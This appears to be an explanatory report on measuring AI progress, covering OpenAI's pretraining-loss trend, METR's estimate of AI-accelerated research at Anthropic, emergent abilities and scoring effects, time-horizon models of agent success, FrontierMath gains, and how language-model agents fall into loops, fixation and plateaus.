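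A gain from 40% to 47% in the probability of the correct token compounds because it applies to every token. Over 100 tokens of code, a fall of 0.15 in the average loss makes the correct continuation about three million times as probable (e^15).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit left out an unreleased internal model. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Other reasonable fits give anything from about four to ten, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

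The slow decline before 2026 was also uneven. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. At 0.022 a year, the total decline up to February 2026 is about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The gentle early slope is therefore an average of one large drop and a long flat stretch, which ended when the loss began to fall with GPT-5.3.

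### Similar loss, very different ability

Lower loss has not reliably meant higher scores. If it had, the ECI would have stalled between 2023 and 2025 and surged in 2026. Instead, it began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index, shows a break in early 2026.

GPT-4o and o3, for example, have similar losses, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the ECI and o3 scores 149. That 22-point gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nearly all of it must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

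Anthropic's experience was the same. Techkoll reports that Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI but barely changed loss.

That explains the gains of 2024 and 2025, but not the missing surge in 2026. In a short note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in a second way, in how much they gain from writing more output tokens, and that OpenAI's models may have relied on the two sources of ability in different proportions over time. Both indices let models write at length, so they reflect both sources, while loss reflects only one.

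Suppose a score rises 16 points a year. In 2025, 14 of those points come from better use of long outputs and 2 from better pretraining. In 2026, 4 come from better use of long outputs and 12 from better pretraining. The score rises in a straight line even though the contribution of pretraining has grown sixfold.

The example also shows a weakness in the idea, which requires the gains from long outputs to shrink just as the gains from pretraining grow, and by a similar amount. That would be a coincidence unless a company moved staff and computing power from one to the other. Limiting every model to the same short output would test the hypothesis. If it is right, scores under that limit should bend upwards in early 2026, as the loss bends downwards. METR presents the explanation as tentative, and its notes get less review than its research reports.

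There may also be a simpler reason. A given fall in loss on OpenAI's code doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in benchmark scores, so even a large fall may not visibly change those scores within nine months. Pachocki links models with losses below 0.8 to large gains in mathematics and computer security, but a broad index gives little weight to a few spectacular results in one field. He also expects further important abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.7, though he says he doesn't know which ones.

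### Was OpenAI catching up?

In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thinks the bend in OpenAI's loss has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, just after the bend, Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then quickly used computing power it hadn't been able to use before. The next large model came five or six months later, which is enough time for another training run if outsiders are right that such runs take three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis but doesn't claim to have proved it.

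The published numbers are compatible with a delay. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23 in about four years between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, or just under 0.06 a year. A company improving steadily at that rate would have reached the same loss without a bend in its trend line. If gw is right, the decline should return to roughly that rate once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If loss instead keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, the delay will explain much less.

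Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives some support to gw's account. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so the shapes of their curves can be compared but the levels can't. gw's account roughly predicts a sharp bend for OpenAI, which had the delay, and a faint one for Anthropic, which didn't, though the faint bend still needs another explanation.

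The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's worry, doubts he is right, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the published values may not account for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o.

Suppose that a file has 250 tokens and GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 on each, a total of 227.5. If a new tokeniser splits the same file into 225 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.01. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and its successors, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It wouldn't create the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the method again. So tokenisation could explain part of the sevenfold ratio, but probably not the bend.

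### What sped up Anthropic?

The most detailed evidence about a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, a small METR team examined internal scores, training data and staffing figures at Anthropic. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

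The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

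METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster progress began.

Outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure but not the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was contributing.

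Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the estimate implies. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing as before, the contribution from methods must triple for total progress to double (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra starts with a range of four to nine times, then settles on about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

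Some Anthropic employees gave a similar estimate, of up to 12 times, in informal Slack polls. METR gave those answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in labour, unless the gain comes from many smaller jobs. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, considers her figure very uncertain.

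Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress can speed up without more research effort if it has become easier. Reinforcement learning may have made easy improvements available. The less of Anthropic's faster pace one attributes to AI labour, the more one has to attribute to such improvements.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that has grown since that year, gives a specific version of this explanation. In response to METR's assessment, the blogger compared each company's ECI record separately. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025 instead. Each company thus sped up once, by about the same factor, and the simplest explanation would be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Few people credited coding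 agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when agents were still too weak to have caused it.

Suppose company A's rate rises from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and company B's from 10 to 20 in late 2025. The industry's best score first rises at A's 16 points a year, then at B's 20 once B overtakes A. B's rate has doubled, but the industry's has risen by only a quarter. Lorica reports that METR's estimate similarly falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years, or tuning models too closely to benchmarks, could have inflated its result.

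Late adoption of reasoning training would raise the rate of progress once, after which it would hold steady, whereas acceleration by AI should continue as the assistants improve, unless something else limits it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but one year of noisy scores is too short to show whether the rate is still rising.

### Mythos Preview: a jump, a steeper line or both

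Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The review found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them.

A model can get ahead of the trend by being unusually large. Mythos was about five times as expensive as its predecessor, which suggests it was much bigger. An increase in size like this makes progress come sooner, but no company can repeat it with every release. Anthropic's models had also been behind on the ECI, so some of the gain may have been catching up.

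Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models in METR's data show that the underlying rate of progress has changed, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend line. The data on public models alone could still be explained by Mythos being a one-time jump, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

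The data are also consistent with a combination of a one-off jump and a lasting speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the points well. A line without a jump has to be steeper to reach the same scores, so some of the 1.9 could be a one-off gain that METR's calculation treats as a lasting change of rate. dprkay had to guess which model family each unreleased model belonged to and left out the smaller Sonnet models, so the exact figure is very uncertain. Even so, a jump followed by faster progress is a reasonable central case.

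### Slower growth in companies' own work

All of these rates come from prepared tests or from predicting text. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths predicted from a model's ECI score were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

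Part of that gap was to be expected, because companies' own projects are messier than METR's tasks and converting ECI scores into time horizons adds its own error. If those were the only problems, the gap would stay at a roughly constant multiple, and the length of the real tasks that AI could complete would still double at the same rate. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of the tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Five months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason not to assume that work inside companies is speeding up at the same rate as benchmark results.

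## Why an ability can appear suddenly on a single task

Trend lines average over many tasks, but on a single task, one model after another can fail almost every time until a new one succeeds. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such jumps happen inside the models or come from the way people score the models' answers, and there is good evidence for both. On long tasks, steady progress can also look sudden because success depends on getting many steps right in a row.

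### Emergent abilities and the scoring argument

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose just as sharply at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

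If abilities appear suddenly, the results of small models can't predict what larger ones will do. The largest version of GPT-3, for example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

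Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Most of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
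|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by 1.5 at each step, but the all-or-nothing score rises by about 8 points at the first step and 51 at the second. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. A model with a true score of 0.24% has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models adding two four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same answers by how many token changes would correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests,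 appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model's top choice was correct.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, small models were already assigning higher probabilities to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they argued that compounding errors couldn't fully explain the jumps, because they also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a multiple-choice score also hides gradual progress, since it changes only when the correct option becomes more probable than the others. When they scored the probabilities instead, LaMDA's jumps on such tests disappeared.

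### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. One of the four was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%.

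Du and colleagues still found a threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. Another continuous measure, the squared error of the probabilities, was already improving at losses above 2.2, before models reached the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this measure can improve without the model getting better at the task. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually rather than jumping. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, which is why it is so far from OpenAI's losses of below 1.

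An ability can also seem to appear suddenly by chance, because researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing. The chance of success rose gradually with size. If it rises from 30% to 60% between two sizes, someone who trains one model of each may see the smaller one fail completely and the larger one do well.

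The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They also found a real minimum size, since no single-layer model could do the task. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which an ability first appears in a single series of models may be a poor guide to the size it requires.

The researchers found a similar split in an existing model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 versions by resetting parts of it at random, then trained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some still failed while others did at least as well as guessing, and above 20%, all 80 scored around that level or higher. Much of the apparent jump in knowledge therefore came from learning to follow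 the format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced some jumps to changes inside the model. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. All the models at the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, and the probability of the correct token jumped from one saved version to the next.

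At the same moment, there was a change in several attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the new patterns caused the jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found abrupt changes during training, in several continuous measures at once.

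*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. Training a frontier model dozens of times would cost far too much, so the most direct evidence comes from narrow skills in small models, and nobody knows how much luck affects what a new frontier model can do.

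### From steps to a half-life

Long tasks work like the five-digit sum. If a model completes each of n independent steps with accuracy p, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. A small increase in p raises this success rate by about n × p^(n−1) times that increase. On a 50-step task, adding 0.1 percentage points to per-step accuracy raises the success rate by about 0.03 points if accuracy starts at 90%, and by about 3 points if it starts at 99%. An improvement too small to notice in one model can therefore produce a clear gain in a later, more accurate one.

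The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Suppose each step takes a person d minutes. A task of t minutes then has t ÷ d steps, and the chance of success is p^(t/d). If T is the 50% time horizon, p^(T/d) must equal one half, and substituting this gives

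success = 2^(−t/T).

An agent's time horizon, T, works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 25% for a four-hour task and 6% for an eight-hour task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of getting through two, because it has to succeed on both days.

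For a required success rate s, the horizon is T × log₂(1/s), where T is the half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 T, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 T. With a two-hour half-life, those are 39 minutes and less than two minutes. If the half-life doubles every seven months, models reach 80% reliability on a task about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% almost four years after. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November data, the delays are about 6 and 22 months.

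The half-life model also predicts how quickly success on a single task should rise. For success to go from 10% to 90%, the half-life must grow about 22-fold, however long the task is. That takes four and a half doublings, or 16 months even at the recent pace. The half-life model can therefore explain progress that looks fast over a few generations of language models, but not a jump from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding between two releases a few months apart.

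### Why one failure rate does not fit

In the first check, the half-life model used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes to predict an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter.

Later results fit less well. On METR's newer set of tasks, nine of the ten strongest models analysed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* have 80% horizons that are at most a quarter of their 50% horizons, rather than the predicted third. Claude Opus 4.6 is even further from a third. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, so its predicted 80% horizon is nearly four hours, but METR's curve gave little more than one hour.

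METR looked at GPT-5's repeated attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5's failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would have a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a three-hour one. In six independent attempts, METR's usual number, it should then get the same result every time on only about 3% to 7% of tasks of these lengths. The actual share was about two-thirds. Across METR's tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, against about 60% expected if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on a task's length.

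The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. One two-hour task may consist of routine steps, while another includes a step the model can't do. Once the model learns that step, it can go from never solving the task to solving it nearly every time, without the long transition the half-life model predicts.

The pattern also makes repeated attempts less useful. If a model had a 50% chance of solving every task on each attempt, six attempts would solve about 98% of tasks at least once. If it instead always failed a third of the tasks, always solved another third, and had a 50% chance on the rest, six attempts would solve about 66%.

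Ord foresaw that a set of tasks might mix easy and hard ones. Each task could then have a constant failure rate even if the average rate was not constant. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the others. Its average success is then 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, success on two-hour tasks would be only 34%, the square of 58%. The average falls more slowly because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

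By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that horizon curves can't establish this. Most recent curves are flat enough that declining, constant or rising failure rates within each task could have produced them, given the right mixture of task difficulties.

The same paper tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to work through a chain of either 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the first 24 identical in both versions. It got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. This is equivalent to accuracy per step falling from about 99.4% to 98.6%. For a second model, which did 48 or 96 steps, the gap in success on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points.

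Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The calculations were artificial and the models small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software projects. But the result undermines the assumption that p stays the same as n grows, even without counting errors that cause further errors. The half-life model is still a useful rough guide to average success, but it is a poor description of how an agent fails on a particular task.

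### FrontierMath: from 2% to 94%

Scores on a whole benchmark can rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 to 24% after the announcement. Forecasters' median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%.

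Longer-range forecasts were far off. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd published projections of existing trends to the end of 2026, including a score of 32% on FrontierMath. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September.

Progress can seem sudden partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Measuring progress by the odds of success corrects for this, because steady progress on the standard S-shaped curve multiplies the odds by the same factor each year.

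| Date | Score | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, before o3 | 2% | 0.02 | – |
| December 2024, after o3 | 24% | 0.32 | 15 times |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 | 2.2 times |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 | 23 times |

If the odds had kept growing at their 2025 rate, the score would have been about 55% in September 2026. The shape of the curve therefore explains only a small part of the rise from 41% to 94%.

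The starting point is uncertain, though. In Epoch AI's database, o3-mini scored 11% in January 2025 and GPT-5 only 27% in August, so the 24% announced with o3 may partly reflect how OpenAI ran the test. Starting from 11% makes progress in 2025 look much faster, but that rate would still have led to only about 71% by September 2026. The scores alone don't show whether models improved on these problems much faster in 2026 or the later runs benefited from more attempts, better tools or more computing power.

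### Sudden usefulness and steady averages

Better scoring can remove a jump from a chart, but the jump matters just as much to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find a smoother measure only after they have seen the jump.

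Suppose a company will hand over a 50-step job only to a model that succeeds at least 90% of the time. The model then needs to be about 99.8% accurate on each step. A model that is 99% accurate on each step finishes the job 61% of the time, so the company doesn't use it. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point is enough for the company to hand over all of these jobs at once.

Measuring individual steps gives some warning, but not an exact forecast. If researchers know only that a model's accuracy is between 98.5% and 99.5% per step, its success rate on the 50-step job could be anywhere from 47% to 78%.

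Threshold effects don't explain why an average over many different tasks would start to rise faster. If an index has 240 tasks with evenly spread thresholds, and models improve steadily enough to pass five more each month, the index rises in a straight line by about two percentage points a month, even though each task goes suddenly from impossible to solved. The index speeds up only if the models improve faster or reach a group of tasks with similar thresholds. The faster rise in broad indices since 2024 therefore needs either a cause that affects many tasks at once, such as reasoning training, or a change in the mix of tests.

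## How agents get stuck: loops, fixation and plateaus

Agents usually keep working after making a mistake that causes the task to fail. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studied eight agents that answer questions by searching and found that they made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after such a mistake. Agents waste effort when they loop, repeating failed actions, or fixate on one wrong approach. They can also reach a plateau, where more time, tokens or money brings no further progress, even though they may still be doing sensible work.

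### An example of each

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, had agents find their way around a hidden grid. They illustrate a loop with an agent that walks up and down a corridor it has already searched:

| Move | Position | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | middle | 0 |
| 1 | top | 0 |
| 2 | middle | 0 |
| 3 | bottom | 0 |
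| 4 | middle | 1 |
| 5 | top | 2 |
| 6 | middle | 4 |
| 7 | bottom | 5 |

The score adds up the closed circuits in the agent's path, every pass along the same stretch after the second, and every visit to the same cell after the second. Going somewhere and coming back doesn't raise the score, because even an efficient search involves some backtracking. The count restarts whenever the agent makes progress.

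Fixation is harder to spot than looping. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model has a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining queries near it. Every query was different, so a check for repeated actions would have missed this. Across all the tasks and budgets in the study, simple search rules beat the language models.

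Agents can also become fixated very early. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gave agents 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two partners, one better than the other. The agents typically settled on a partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard statistical rule that keeps testing uncertain options mostly chose the better partner. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes similar behaviour in puzzle games, where an agent may keep rearranging familiar objects and never discover the interaction it needs.

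Agents reached a plateau in a METR experiment where they tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, largely new combinations of the same few settings. Claude Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after the last change it kept. Adjusting settings was reasonable and had worked earlier in the runs, but there was little left to gain from it.

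### How errors lead to more errors

A model continues from text that includes its own earlier mistakes. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, planted errors led to more new ones. To check whether a long context alone made models worse, the researchers also measured accuracy at turn 100 with an error-free record. The models included Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three with more than 200 billion: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

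The three largest models were nearly perfect with that record, so length alone did not cause their errors. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of errors in the record self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, which is why a few worked examples in a prompt help it. A record full of wrong answers is also a pattern to continue, and larger models are better at picking up patterns. That may be why increasing model size fixed the problem with long contexts but not self-conditioning.

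Qwen3's reasoning models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a likely continuation, and the models' earlier chains of thought were no longer in the context, so they approached each turn afresh. If the second reason matters more, agents may be less protected from their earlier mistakes than this result suggests, because past actions and their results usually stay in the context.

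Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, using failed runs that another team had annotated. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because the count included categories such as "inefficient plan", which can have other causes, and because nobody reran the tasks with the errors removed.

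### Early assumptions that persist

A wrong guess about what the user wants can do similar damage. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

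In one of the study's problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour and he gains only 12. Models in the study often answered too early and then relied too heavily on their first answer when they received more information.

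Scores were on average 39% lower in conversation than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not to blame. Stronger models and reasoning models did no better:

| Model | Share of its single-message score kept in conversation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% |
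| GPT-4.1 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 61% |

Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times to compare good runs with bad ones. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A model could often still do the task, but its success depended on how the conversation happened to go.

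Reasoning thus helped models avoid arithmetic errors but not wrong assumptions, possibly because a model can check its arithmetic against the numbers it has, but can't check a guess about what the user wants until the user says more. Reasoning models also gave answers a third longer, and the study found that longer answers contained more assumptions, which the model could later mistake for the user's requirements.

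Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a defect in the models' abilities. A training experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, partly supports this view. Chen and colleagues trained small models to behave in conversation as the same models did when given all the information in one message. This brought scores to between 92% and 100% of the single-message level, so the models evidently already had the ability. But Chen and colleagues also report that even frontier models still had the problem in May 2026, a year after the original study.

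### Choices narrow before a loop begins

A loop looks like a sudden breakdown, but the warning signs can appear long before it. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work by typing commands. They tracked action entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an agent's next action is. For a set of possible actions with probabilities p, the entropy is

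H = −Σ p ln(p).

If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. In the first case, an agent that has just tried one of the actions will try a different one after 1.3 turns on average. In the second, an agent that has just tried the 97% action will take 33 turns on average (1 ÷ 0.03) to try a different one. It can still switch, but it may run out of time before it does.

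Duan and colleagues estimated entropy from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its actions. They used a statistical test to check whether entropy tended to be lower in each agent's recent turns than in runs that never looped. Entropy began to fall below the normal range tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started.

Klear-8B-SFT looped in 26.7% of runs. The larger Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B looped about half as often, in 13.7% of runs, but the two models differ in much more than size.

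Falling entropy could be a cause of loops or only an early symptom. Choosing actions more randomly when the risk of a loop rose reduced the two loop rates to 22.9% and 8.2%, which suggests that falling entropy is part of the cause. But most of the loops remained, particularly in the smaller model. Entropy could be falling because of self-conditioning, since each repeated command adds another example of that command to the context.

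### Scaffolds with no limit on retries

How long a loop lasts depends on the scaffold. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agent programs that could repeat costly actions with no effective limit. Its tool traces every route in the source code by which a model's output can trigger another model call or tool call, then checks whether a limit covers that route.

In one program they found, Bisheng, the scaffold keeps calling the model as long as its output contains a tool request. If the model requests a web search, for example, the scaffold adds the request and a reply to the context and calls the model again with the longer text. The code sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit. It has a command to leave a loop, but this ends only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests, and the outer loop continues.

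The tool flagged 74 cases in 6,549 code repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Those projects make up less than 1% of the repositories, though the tool may have missed some cases. The count includes programs that could run without end, whether or not they ever did. The study didn't compare models, and a better model would only make such a fault less likely to matter. Common agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but developers leave the limits out, set them too high or apply them to the wrong part of the program. A working limit saves money but doesn't get the agent past the obstacle.

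### Failing to look and failing to use what was found

An agent can get stuck because it hasn't found something it needs or because it doesn't use what it has found. Researchers call the first a failure of exploration and the second a failure of exploitation. Park and colleagues designed their grid to tell the two apart without access to a model's reasoning.

The agent sees only the cell it is in and the directions open to it. Some cells contain items that it can activate only after activating others, and the task ends when it activates the goal. The items have random codes for names, so general knowledge doesn't help. Before every move, the researchers work out which destinations would be useful:

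- If no known item is ready to activate, the agent has to explore, so a wasted move is an exploration error.
- If the goal is ready, or the agent has seen the whole map, it only has to use what it knows, so a wasted move is an exploitation error.
- If there are both items ready and cells unseen, either choice is acceptable, and a wasted move counts as both kinds of error.

A move counts as wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. When there are several destinations, an agent walking back and forth is always getting closer to one of them, so a move that raises the repetition score also counts as wasted.

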